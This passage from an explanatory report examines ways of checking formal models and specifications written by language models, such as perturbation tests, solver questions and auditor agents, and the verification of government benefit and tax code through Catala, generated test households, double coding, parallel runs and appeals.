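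Suppose a shop expects demand for 100 units and can store 120. Each unit costs 2 to buy, and each lost sale costs 10. The cheapest plan is to buy 100 units for 200. If storage falls to a thousandth of its original capacity, or 0.12 units, the shop loses 99.88 sales and the cost rises to 0.12 × 2 + 99.88 × 10 = 999.04.

| Model | Original cost | Cost with a thousandth of the storage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
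| Correct | 200 | 999.04 | Pass |
| No storage limit | 200 | 200 | Warning |
| Each unit takes up only half its real space | 200 | 998.08 | Pass |

All three models give the right cost on the original data. The test finds the missing limit but not the wrong coefficient, because it only checks whether the answer changes. It would miss a reversed sign for the same reason. If the model subtracts 10 for each lost sale, the shop buys nothing and the calculated cost is −1,000. Dividing the cost of a lost sale by 1,000 changes this to −1, so the model passes.

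The test can also give false alarms. If the shop pays a fixed delivery fee of 5, the total is 205. Cutting the fee to almost nothing changes the total by only 2.4%, so ReLoop warns that the fee is missing even though the model includes it.

To guard against harmful repairs, ReLoop undoes any repair that changes the optimal value by more than 4%. This rule can also undo good ones. If there is storage for only 80 units, the correct cost is 80 × 2 + 20 × 10 = 360, while a model without the storage limit gives 200. Adding the limit raises the cost by 80%, so ReLoop would return to the faulty model. The warning could still help a person who reads it.

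Lian and colleagues measured what each part of ReLoop contributes by adding the parts one at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Parts in use | MAMO-ComplexLP: Claude Opus 4.6 | MAMO-ComplexLP: DeepSeek-V3.2 | RetailOpt-190: Claude Opus 4.6 | RetailOpt-190: DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written directly | 70.4 | 60.1 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics written before the code | 73.9 | 59.6 | 31.1 | 3.7 |
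| Repair of code that fails or has no solution | 75.4 | 60.6 | 31.1 | 5.8 |
| Perturbation tests | 79.8 | 62.6 | 31.1 | 5.8 |

On MAMO's complex problems, the perturbation tests corrected 11 of Claude's answers and spoiled two. Lian and colleagues explain that the tests didn't help on the retail problems because most errors there were structural. The program divided up the problem wrongly, but its answers still changed plausibly when the numbers changed. Another weakness is that the same language model writes the code and lists what the code should contain, so a rule missing from one may well be missing from the other.

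### Small questions from the solver

A language model may be able to judge a single concrete case even when it can't judge a whole optimization model. *VeriSimpl* uses a solver to produce such cases. A language model first writes up to ten programs for the same problem. For each constraint in a program, the solver looks for three sets of values: one that meets the constraint with room to spare, one that meets it exactly and one that breaks it. The language model then judges from the problem description alone whether each set is allowed.

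In one example, a timber company has a storage capacity of 200,000, but the program divides this by 10,000 and limits the stock to 20. The solver returns stock values of 19, 20 and 21. The description clearly allows all three, so the language model answers that 21 is allowed, which contradicts the program's limit.

Other questions test the objective. The solver finds the program's best plan, and the language model calculates one value in that plan from all the others. For the timber company, the language model calculated the profit from the purchases, sales and stock. Its figure differed from the program's because the program had counted the same storage cost several times.

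VeriSimpl selects the program that agrees with the language model most often. This raised average accuracy across four collections of problems from 56.6% to 65.5% with GPT-4o, and from 62.5% to 72.8% with DeepSeek-R1. Repairing programs using only the solver's error messages gave 59.1% with GPT-4o and 67.9% with DeepSeek-R1.

A program that passes every question might need less human checking. With GPT-4o, an average of 91.5% of such programs were correct, but only 34.2% of all correct programs passed every question. With DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 78.5% and 23.0%. These averages weight every collection equally, including one with only 17 problems, where DeepSeek-R1's result works out to two correct programs out of the three that passed. On NL4Opt, by far the largest collection, 95.7% of the DeepSeek-R1 programs that passed every question were correct, compared with 88.8% of all its answers.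 Passing every question is therefore useful evidence of correctness on simple problems, but most correct programs don't pass them all.

VeriSimpl draws its questions from the program's own constraints, so none of them targets a rule the program lacks. The solver's values may break such a rule, but only by chance. ReLoop is better suited to finding missing rules because it starts from the description. But it would pass the timber program's storage limit, since the profit would still change when the capacity did.

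### Tests written from the description

Zadorojniy and colleagues adapt a method from software testing. One language-model agent reads the description and defines what every solution must specify, such as how many gearbox housings and brackets a plant should make. Another agent writes tests in those terms, so the same tests can apply to models with different formulas. A third writes an optimization model to try the tests on. If the model fails, the agents write new tests and a new model, and repeat this until a model passes. This took fewer than three rounds on average.

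A fourth agent measures the quality of the tests by planting an error in the optimization model, for example by changing a limit of 8 hours to 7. If the tests still pass, they have missed the error. On about 100 problems from the NLP4LP collection, the tests detected 76% of the planted errors when o1-preview filled all four roles, and 69% when GPT-4o, a weaker language model, wrote the optimization models.

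Whether a test detects an error depends partly on whether the altered constraint binds, meaning that the best plan goes right up to its limit. Suppose *d* of a model's *m* constraints bind, and changing any of these would rule out the original best plan. Zadorojniy and colleagues prove that tests which check for this plan will then detect an error in a randomly chosen constraint with a probability of at least

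*d* ÷ *m*

If four of ten constraints bind, the guaranteed chance of detection is 40%. Testing with different data can raise that chance because other constraints may then bind, just as lower patient numbers exposed the error in the clinic model.

The researchers also tried the tests on nine models whose answers differed from the published references. Seven were correct and two were wrong. The tests rejected both wrong models and two correct ones, so half of the rejections were false. Nine models are too few to estimate an error rate. The method also relies on the model agreeing with the tests, but both come from the same description, often through the same language model. If both contain the same misreading, the model passes and the process stops.

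### Language models as auditors

The most direct check is to have a language model compare the description with the formulas and the code. This check is useful only if it rarely reports errors in correct models, because people soon ignore a tool that often raises false alarms.

OptArgus is an auditing system built on the catalogue of 83 modelling errors described earlier. It has specialist agents for objectives, variables, constraints and implementation. A coordinating agent chooses which specialists to use and can request a second opinion when a finding depends on another part of the model. A fixed procedure then removes duplicate findings and ranks the rest, leaving the report empty if there are none.

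*OptArgus* compares this system with a single call to the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which received the same catalogue.

| Test | Single call | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reports on 484 correct models | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Right family of error ranked first, in 1,266 models with one planted error | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Exact type of error ranked first, in the same models | 33.9% | 40.3% |
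| F1 score on 6,292 real outputs | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The largest improvement is in the number of correct models wrongly flagged, which fell from about 250 to 71. The F1 score combines the share of faulty outputs that a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If both shares were about 62%, for instance, the score would be 0.617. Experts had judged 33% of the real outputs to be wrong, so a detector that flagged every output would score about 0.50. The single call was hardly better than that, and OptArgus was clearly better but still far from reliable. A stronger language model would probably improve both.

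*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds textbook knowledge to the comparison. In the paper's example, GPT-4o-mini wrote a model of a flow network but left out the rule that whatever enters an intermediate point must also leave it. The description didn't state this rule. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to treat the task as a maximum flow problem, a standard type in operations research, it included the rule.

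Opt-Verifier first has a language model outline the problem description, listing the general type of problem, the variant, and the detailed constraints. After the system has written an optimization model, another agent translates it back into an outline of the same kind, and a third compares the two outlines. In a separate check, one agent describes the solver's solution in words, and another looks for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it. If either check finds a problem, the system revises the optimization model.

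With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the full system solved 45.0% of the IndustryOR problems. It solved 29.0% without the comparison of outlines and 41.0% without the check on the answer. On MAMO's complex problems, the corresponding figures were 66.7%, 55.2% and 53.1%. Both checks seem to help, though how much depends on the problems.

A direct test of the checks is less convincing. Liu and colleagues used 30 correct models and 270 altered by deleting or rewriting parts. Precision, the share of rejected models that were faulty, ranged from 83% to 93%. But nine out of ten models in the test were faulty, so a checker that rejected everything would have had a precision of 90% and missed no faulty models. The comparison of outlines also had an advantage, because it used outlines based on models that people had labelled by hand. In normal use, a language model writes the outline and can get it wrong.

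Textbook knowledge can also introduce errors, such as an unnecessary return leg for the dispatcher's electric van.

### Examples and deliberately wrong outputs

Software specifications can be tested against known pairs of inputs and outputs, even before anyone has written the program. Lahiri (2024) proposed measuring the quality of specifications this way in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*. A specification that rejects a correct output is too strict. To check whether it is too loose, the tester changes the correct output to a wrong one and sees whether the specification still accepts it.

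One example is the rule for the elements that two lists share. The original specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right result is [2, 3].

| Proposed result | Should the specification accept it? | Original rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 4] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
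| [2, 2] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The original rule rejects two of the three wrong results. It accepts the other, an empty list, because it has no elements that could break the rule. The corrected version also requires the result to include every element that appears in both lists.

Many specifications contain phrases such as "for every element", which a computer can't always test by running them as ordinary code. Lahiri's method uses symbolic reasoning to check whether these specifications hold for a particular input and output. Lahiri reports that such tests found five errors that human reviewers had missed. The reviewers had labelled three specifications wrongly, and two others contradicted themselves because of copying errors.

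*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Before the program runs, the verifier checks whether the specification guarantees each test's expected result. The paper describes these tests as effective at revealing output conditions that are too loose.

The scores depend on the choice of examples. If every test pair comes from lists with no elements in common, the correct output is always the empty list and the flaw never appears. An altered output may also be acceptable. The corrected rule allows [3, 2] as well as [2, 3], which is a fault only if the user cares about the order. Lahiri therefore measures looseness by the share of altered outputs that a specification rejects, and doesn't require it to reject them all. The test runs automatically, but somebody has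 to supply the correct outputs, so its information about the intent may still have come from a person, as in the tests that consult a user.

### Several attempts at the same specification

Without examples, a system can still generate many specifications from one request and look for agreement. The simplest method is voting, in which a solver groups the specifications that have the same meaning and the system accepts the largest group. This works well if the mistakes differ, since five correct specifications would win against 25 that were each wrong in a different way.

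But language models often repeat the same mistake. Dai and colleagues had Qwen3.6-Flash write 30 specifications for a function called can_arrange, which must return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Five were correct, but eight made the same error, allowing −1 even when such a position exists, so voting selects the error.

For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the right answer is position 1, counting from 0, because the 0 there is smaller than the 6 before it. A faulty program that stops searching too early returns −1. The specification that won the vote accepts −1, so it would not catch the bug.

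Researchers call such shared mistakes correlated errors. Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. If the proportions in this example reflect the language model's real tendencies, 3,000 attempts would produce about 800 copies of the common error and 500 correct specifications. The vote would still pick the error, and the result would look more decisive.

In a round-trip test, a language model translates a specification into ordinary language and then formalizes that text again. The system accepts the specification if a solver proves that the two formal versions are equivalent. This detects unstable translations, but a wrong specification still passes if the model translates it accurately in both directions. A user could compare the ordinary-language text with the original request, but the test does not include that step.

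Dai and colleagues try to make shared errors less likely by having the language model write in two deliberately different formal languages. They first collect ten candidate specifications and cut them into fragments, which become the building blocks of the new languages. Both languages can express every candidate, but they divide it into different blocks. For the formula "if *p*, then *q*", the first language might have one block for "if *p*, then …" and one for *q*, while the second might have separate blocks for "if …, then …", *p* and *q*. The language model therefore can't write the formula with the same structure in both.

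It then writes ten specifications in each language, and the system accepts one only if a solver proves it equivalent to a specification in the other language. For can_arrange, this led to the correct specification.

The researchers tested the methods on two collections of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench, using GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter in two modes. They counted a specification as correct if it rejected no known correct output, accepted at least 80% of them before the solver ran out of time, and detected every faulty program in the test. The correctness figures below are averages over the three model settings.

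| Method | Accepted specifications that were correct, HumanEval+ | The same, LiveCodeBench | Tasks with an accepted specification, HumanEval+ | The same, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 58.1% | 44.3% | 73.3% | 48.8% |
| Round trip | 54.7% | 29.0% | 64.6% | 52.0% |
| Paired languages | 67.3% | 58.2% | 29.8% | 8.8% |

The paired languages are more reliable but resolve far fewer tasks. Leaving some tasks unresolved is justified, because only 39.2% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13.0% of the LiveCodeBench tasks had any correct specification among the initial candidates. The other methods must therefore have accepted wrong ones for many tasks. For a company that wants to verify code, an unresolved task is usually better than a wrong specification that appears to have passed a check. Even so, about a third of the specifications that the paired languages accepted on HumanEval+ were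 not correct by this standard.

The method reduces correlated errors but doesn't eliminate them. On HumanEval+, two wrong specifications had the same meaning in 25.2% of cases when both were in the same language, and in 21.9% when one came from each of the paired languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Both languages come from the same initial candidates, and most of the wrong specifications that were accepted were for tasks with no correct candidate. The results also depend on how the two languages are built. When the researchers built each language from a different random half of the candidates, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by about 15% in relative terms.

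### What the text leaves out

Disagreement between the paired languages can reveal a gap in the request. In one HumanEval+ task, the program must check whether a second word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside a first word, but the task description doesn't mention an empty second word. In one language, eight of ten specifications required the answer "no" for an empty word, while in the other all ten required "yes". Either language alone would have made the answer look settled. Comparing them identifies the question the user needs to decide, but not which answer the user wants.

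If the text omits a requirement altogether, these checks may find no disagreement. None of the inputs to Gap's scheduling program concerned stable hours, so ReLoop would have had no number to change, and an auditor could have found every stated rule in the model. Two specifications in different languages could have been provably equivalent and still have allowed a different schedule every week. Such checks compare a formalization with the request, and sometimes also draw on textbooks or common sense. To find a requirement that none of these contains, someone has to bring in other evidence, such as employees' complaints or the schedules that managers kept rewriting by hand.

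## Checks on code that carries out public rules

An agency can usually check its program against the published law and many past decisions, and often against the results of appeals, which a shop or a robotics firm can seldom do. Even so, Denis Merigoux, a computer scientist and co-creator of the legal programming language Catala, says in Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project* that errors are fairly common in such programs and that there are few ways to ensure they implement the law accurately.

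### The article next to its code

To compare a program with the law, a reader has to know which article each line implements. *Catala* cites an expression from the French income tax program that nobody could trace to its article without knowing what the programmer was thinking.

Catala puts each article of the law side by side with the code for it. A programmer writes the code while a lawyer sits alongside and checks it against the text. The language also follows the structure of statutes, which tend to state a general rule first and exceptions later. American tax law, for example, lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from their income, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. In Catala, the $250,000 limit is the base case and the $500,000 limit is an exception to it, each written next to its own paragraph of the law.

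*Catala*'s developers tried this on the 27 articles of the French Social Security Code that govern family benefits. They compared their program's results with those of the government's official simulator and found no discrepancy. They then read the simulator's public code and found that its programmers had left out the law's exemption from the income cap for families with one child in overseas territories. The comparison had missed this error, presumably because the test households included no such family. The programmers corrected the code after *Catala*'s developers reported the problem.

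Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, describe similar work on French housing benefits, which cost about €18 billion a year. The team needed 50 hours of joint programming and 120 hours of legal research and other tasks for 106 pages of legal text. Some of the errors they found were in the law itself. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 when it should have been €59.47, and a table of figures was missing. The government corrected both in July 2022. Code that used the €459 figure would have followed the published text and still produced the wrong payments. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a paper on the same benefits, treats errors in published texts as a normal part of administration.

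Lawyers can also approve faulty code. In a small study for *Catala*, 18 French law students who had never programmed read code for the American home-sale rule, in which the researchers had reversed a "less than or equal to" sign. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Two of them had spotted the error, so the other five were ready to certify a wrong program. The developers found the results very encouraging, given the students' two-hour introduction. Lawyers who know the statute and the language would probably do better.

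All these projects come from people close to Catala, and no second team coded the same articles in the usual way, so it is hard to tell how much the language contributed and how much came from weeks of close reading. Catala does supply the shared document that Escher and colleagues' mixed teams of lawyers and programmers lacked.

### Households that no rule covers

A test finds an error only if somebody thinks of a household that triggers it. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that generates test households automatically. The tool runs a Catala program on one invented household and records each condition that affected the result, such as whether income exceeded 10,000. A solver then looks for a household that meets the same conditions except the last, such as one with an income of 9,000, and the program runs again. The tool repeats this until it has explored every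 path through the code that it can reach.

The tool looks for households to which no rule applies, and for households to which two exceptions apply with no set priority between them. The researchers planted one error in each of 20 copies of the housing benefits program, and the tool found all 20 in an average of about half a second each.

These errors had been made by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions, all of which create gaps or conflicts. If a programmer types 11,000 instead of 10,000, though, every household still gets exactly one answer, so the tool reports nothing. Somebody has to calculate the right amount by hand to catch the mistake. To make this easier, the tool uses round sums where it can, and in a restricted version of the program 87% of the tests used multiples of 100. But the full program produced 186,390 tests in under seven hours, far more than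 any legal department could check.

The full run also found one real conflict. The law has one rule for people who share a flat and another for people who rent a single bedroom, and both apply to someone who shares a bedroom with a flatmate. Merigoux had already found this by hand and asked the relevant authorities, who considered the case unlikely and gave no interpretation. Until they give one, any answer the program returns for such a tenant depends on the programmer's own interpretation of the law.

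### Several people code the same statute

If several people code a law separately, their differences can show where it needs interpretation. Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley tested this with three legally trained coders, who translated sections of the Australian Copyright Act into a formal logic. In the first week, they worked without any discussion. At the start of the second, they met for two hours to agree on key terms and then coded other sections separately. The researchers measured the similarity between two coders as

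similarity = number of shared items ÷ average number of items per coder

If one coder defines 40 terms and another 60, and 25 are the same, the similarity is 25 ÷ 50 = 50%.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) compares these results with those of a follow-up in which two groups of four law students in Dhaka used a more detailed method. In the table, "tidied" means the researchers had first reconciled differences in wording by hand.

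| Coders | Terms, as written | Terms, tidied | Rules, as written | Rules, tidied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coders, no discussion | 4.3% | 39.6% | 0% | 16.9% |
| Three coders, after agreeing on terms | 57.6% | 84.9% | 1.0% | 38.7% |
| Two groups, independent | 46.8% | 58.2% | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| Two groups, trained and monitored | 88.9% | 97.5% | 86.7% | 97.3% |

The 0% overstates the disagreement because it counts differences in form even when the meaning is the same. For example, one coder may write "if A or B, then C" as one rule and another may write it as two. But some disagreements were about the law. The Act allows fair use of a work for "research or study", which one coder treated as one condition and another as two. An Australian court has considered research and study separately, so treating them as two conditions is probably closer to the law.

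Agreement after discussion is harder to interpret. The groups coded different sections in the two phases of each experiment, and some sections may have been easier to code. In the follow-up, the groups did the monitored work first, and their agreement on rules fell from 86.7% to 18.1% when they coded other sections without monitors. Either the training didn't last or the later sections were harder. Monitors who advise both groups can also lead them to the same mistake, just as a language model may repeat an error across many attempts. An agency would therefore learn most by having people code separately and recording their disagreements before letting them talk.

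A check could also compare programs' decisions rather than their code, as Shay and colleagues did with speeding tickets, because programs with quite different code may treat every claimant identically, while changing a single number may affect thousands of people.

Double coding takes a lot of time. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* gives an anecdotal rate of four to five pages of law a day for a proficient coder. At that rate, each coder would need 21 to 27 working days for the 106 pages on French housing benefits.

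### New code on old cases

Before an agency switches to a new program, it can run the program on, say, 10,000 claims it has already decided and examine where the results differ from the original decisions, without changing anyone's payment.

| Claimants | Number | Change in monthly benefit per person | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid monthly | 9,500 | +2 | +19,000 |
| Paid weekly | 500 | −38 | −19,000 |
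| All | 10,000 | 0 on average | 0 |

The budget is unchanged and the average difference is zero, so a manager who sees only the bottom row will approve the new program. The breakdown shows that 500 people lose 38 a month, but somebody has to work out from the law whether they were overpaid before or will be underpaid from now on.

The French tax authority provides a public example of the first part of this check. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes Mlang, which replaces the ageing software that turns the authority's tax rules into a working program. Its developers reconstructed how the old system worked and thoroughly validated Mlang against the authority's test suite. The authority then began moving its production system to Mlang. This is good evidence that the new software reproduces the old results, but if the old program was based on a misreading of an article of the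 tax code, Mlang would reproduce that error.

Breaking results down by group requires data about real people. IPP's *Real-time housing support* studied a French reform that, in January 2021, began basing housing benefits on income over the previous 12 months. It used records of individuals' incomes to assess who gained and who lost. The study compared two rules, but an agency could use the same method to test software. The clearest result of such a breakdown comes from outside public administration. The company behind the American health-cost model reran it on past patients and confirmed that it ranked Black patients too low.

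Past decisions may themselves be wrong, and this limits what any parallel run can prove. Suppose officials decided 1,000 yes-or-no cases and got 10% wrong, while a new program gets 2% wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The program and the officials then disagree in

1,000 × (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.90) = 98 + 18 = 116 cases

The officials were wrong in 98 of the cases where they and the program disagreed, and the program was wrong in 18. If the agency adjusts the program to match every past decision, it will remove 18 errors from the program and add 98. In two other cases both are wrong, but nobody will check them because the officials and the program agree.

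The objection to treating old decisions as the right answers is strongest for an agency like Colorado's, where auditors found errors in most of the food stamp applications they sampled. An agency can still use old decisions to find cases to review. Where the program and the old decision differ, experienced staff can decide the case from the law, without being told which answer came from the program. They can also review a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

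### Appeals and complaints

When an appeal succeeds, the agency can save the facts of the case and the correct result as a test for every later version of the program. It can also find the rule that caused the error and search its records for everyone else the rule affected, including people who never complained.

The last step is the easiest for agencies to leave out. Terry Carney, then a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in 2017 that income averaging alone could not establish a benefit debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the ruling settled one person's debt while the averaging continued. Conceding individual cases can look like good service, since each person who complains gets a correct result. In the Universal Credit case, four women went to court over a problem that may have affected 85,000 claimants.

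The number of appeals is also a poor measure of where the errors are. If one faulty rule harms 1,000 people of whom 20% appeal, and another harms 5,000 of whom 2% appeal, the agency receives 200 appeals about the first and 100 about the second. It would probably fix the first rule sooner, even though that rule harms fewer people. People who don't know their rights, can't follow the calculation or fear losing what they have are less likely to appeal. Those who never claimed have no decision to appeal, and Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* cites an estimate that more than 30% of benefits in France go unclaimed.

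Appeals also reveal mostly wrongful refusals, because someone who is wrongly refused has a reason to complain, while a student who receives food stamps by mistake does not. An agency that relied on appeals would therefore learn little about rules that are too loose. Random audits of granted claims can find those rules.

### Who has to prove the error

People who challenge a decision often have to show that it is wrong, which is hard if only the agency has the program. According to Kronblad, the court in Gothenburg left the complainant to prove that the school placement program was unlawful, and the suit failed. In Australia, the agency that claimed a debt expected recipients to disprove it with old payslips.

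Requiring an agency to prove its whole program correct in every appeal would be unworkable. It would be more practical for claimants to show that a result looks inconsistent with the law or with their circumstances, and for the agency then to show how it reached that result. The agency can do this far more easily, especially if its software keeps the right records. When a *Catala* program runs on a test case, it can produce a log that links each step of the calculation to the passage of law behind it. A claimant's adviser could follow the log without reading the code.

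Legal rights of access vary and often don't give checkers all they need. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which need not include the source code. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 goes further: it lets the public request agencies' source code, with exceptions for matters such as security, and entitles people to an explanation of the main rules behind an algorithmic decision about them. Neither law specifically requires agencies to publish test results. The French tax authority's test suite is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests that Mlang passed.

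Published code isn't always usable either. Merigoux and colleagues report that the older of the two French housing benefits programs, from about 1997, was public but unreadable. The newer one, from about 2018, was unpublished and in a proprietary language. They had to write their own version from the law, which took one and a half to two person-months, more work than a tenant disputing a month's benefit could do.

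The ministries that supervise the French benefits fund had no access to its code and lacked the expertise to inspect or reproduce it, according to Merigoux and colleagues, who interviewed ten officials. When the fund reported that it could not implement a rule, officials rewrote the regulation. In such a case, someone comparing the code with the published text would find nothing wrong, even though the software's limits had helped shape the text.
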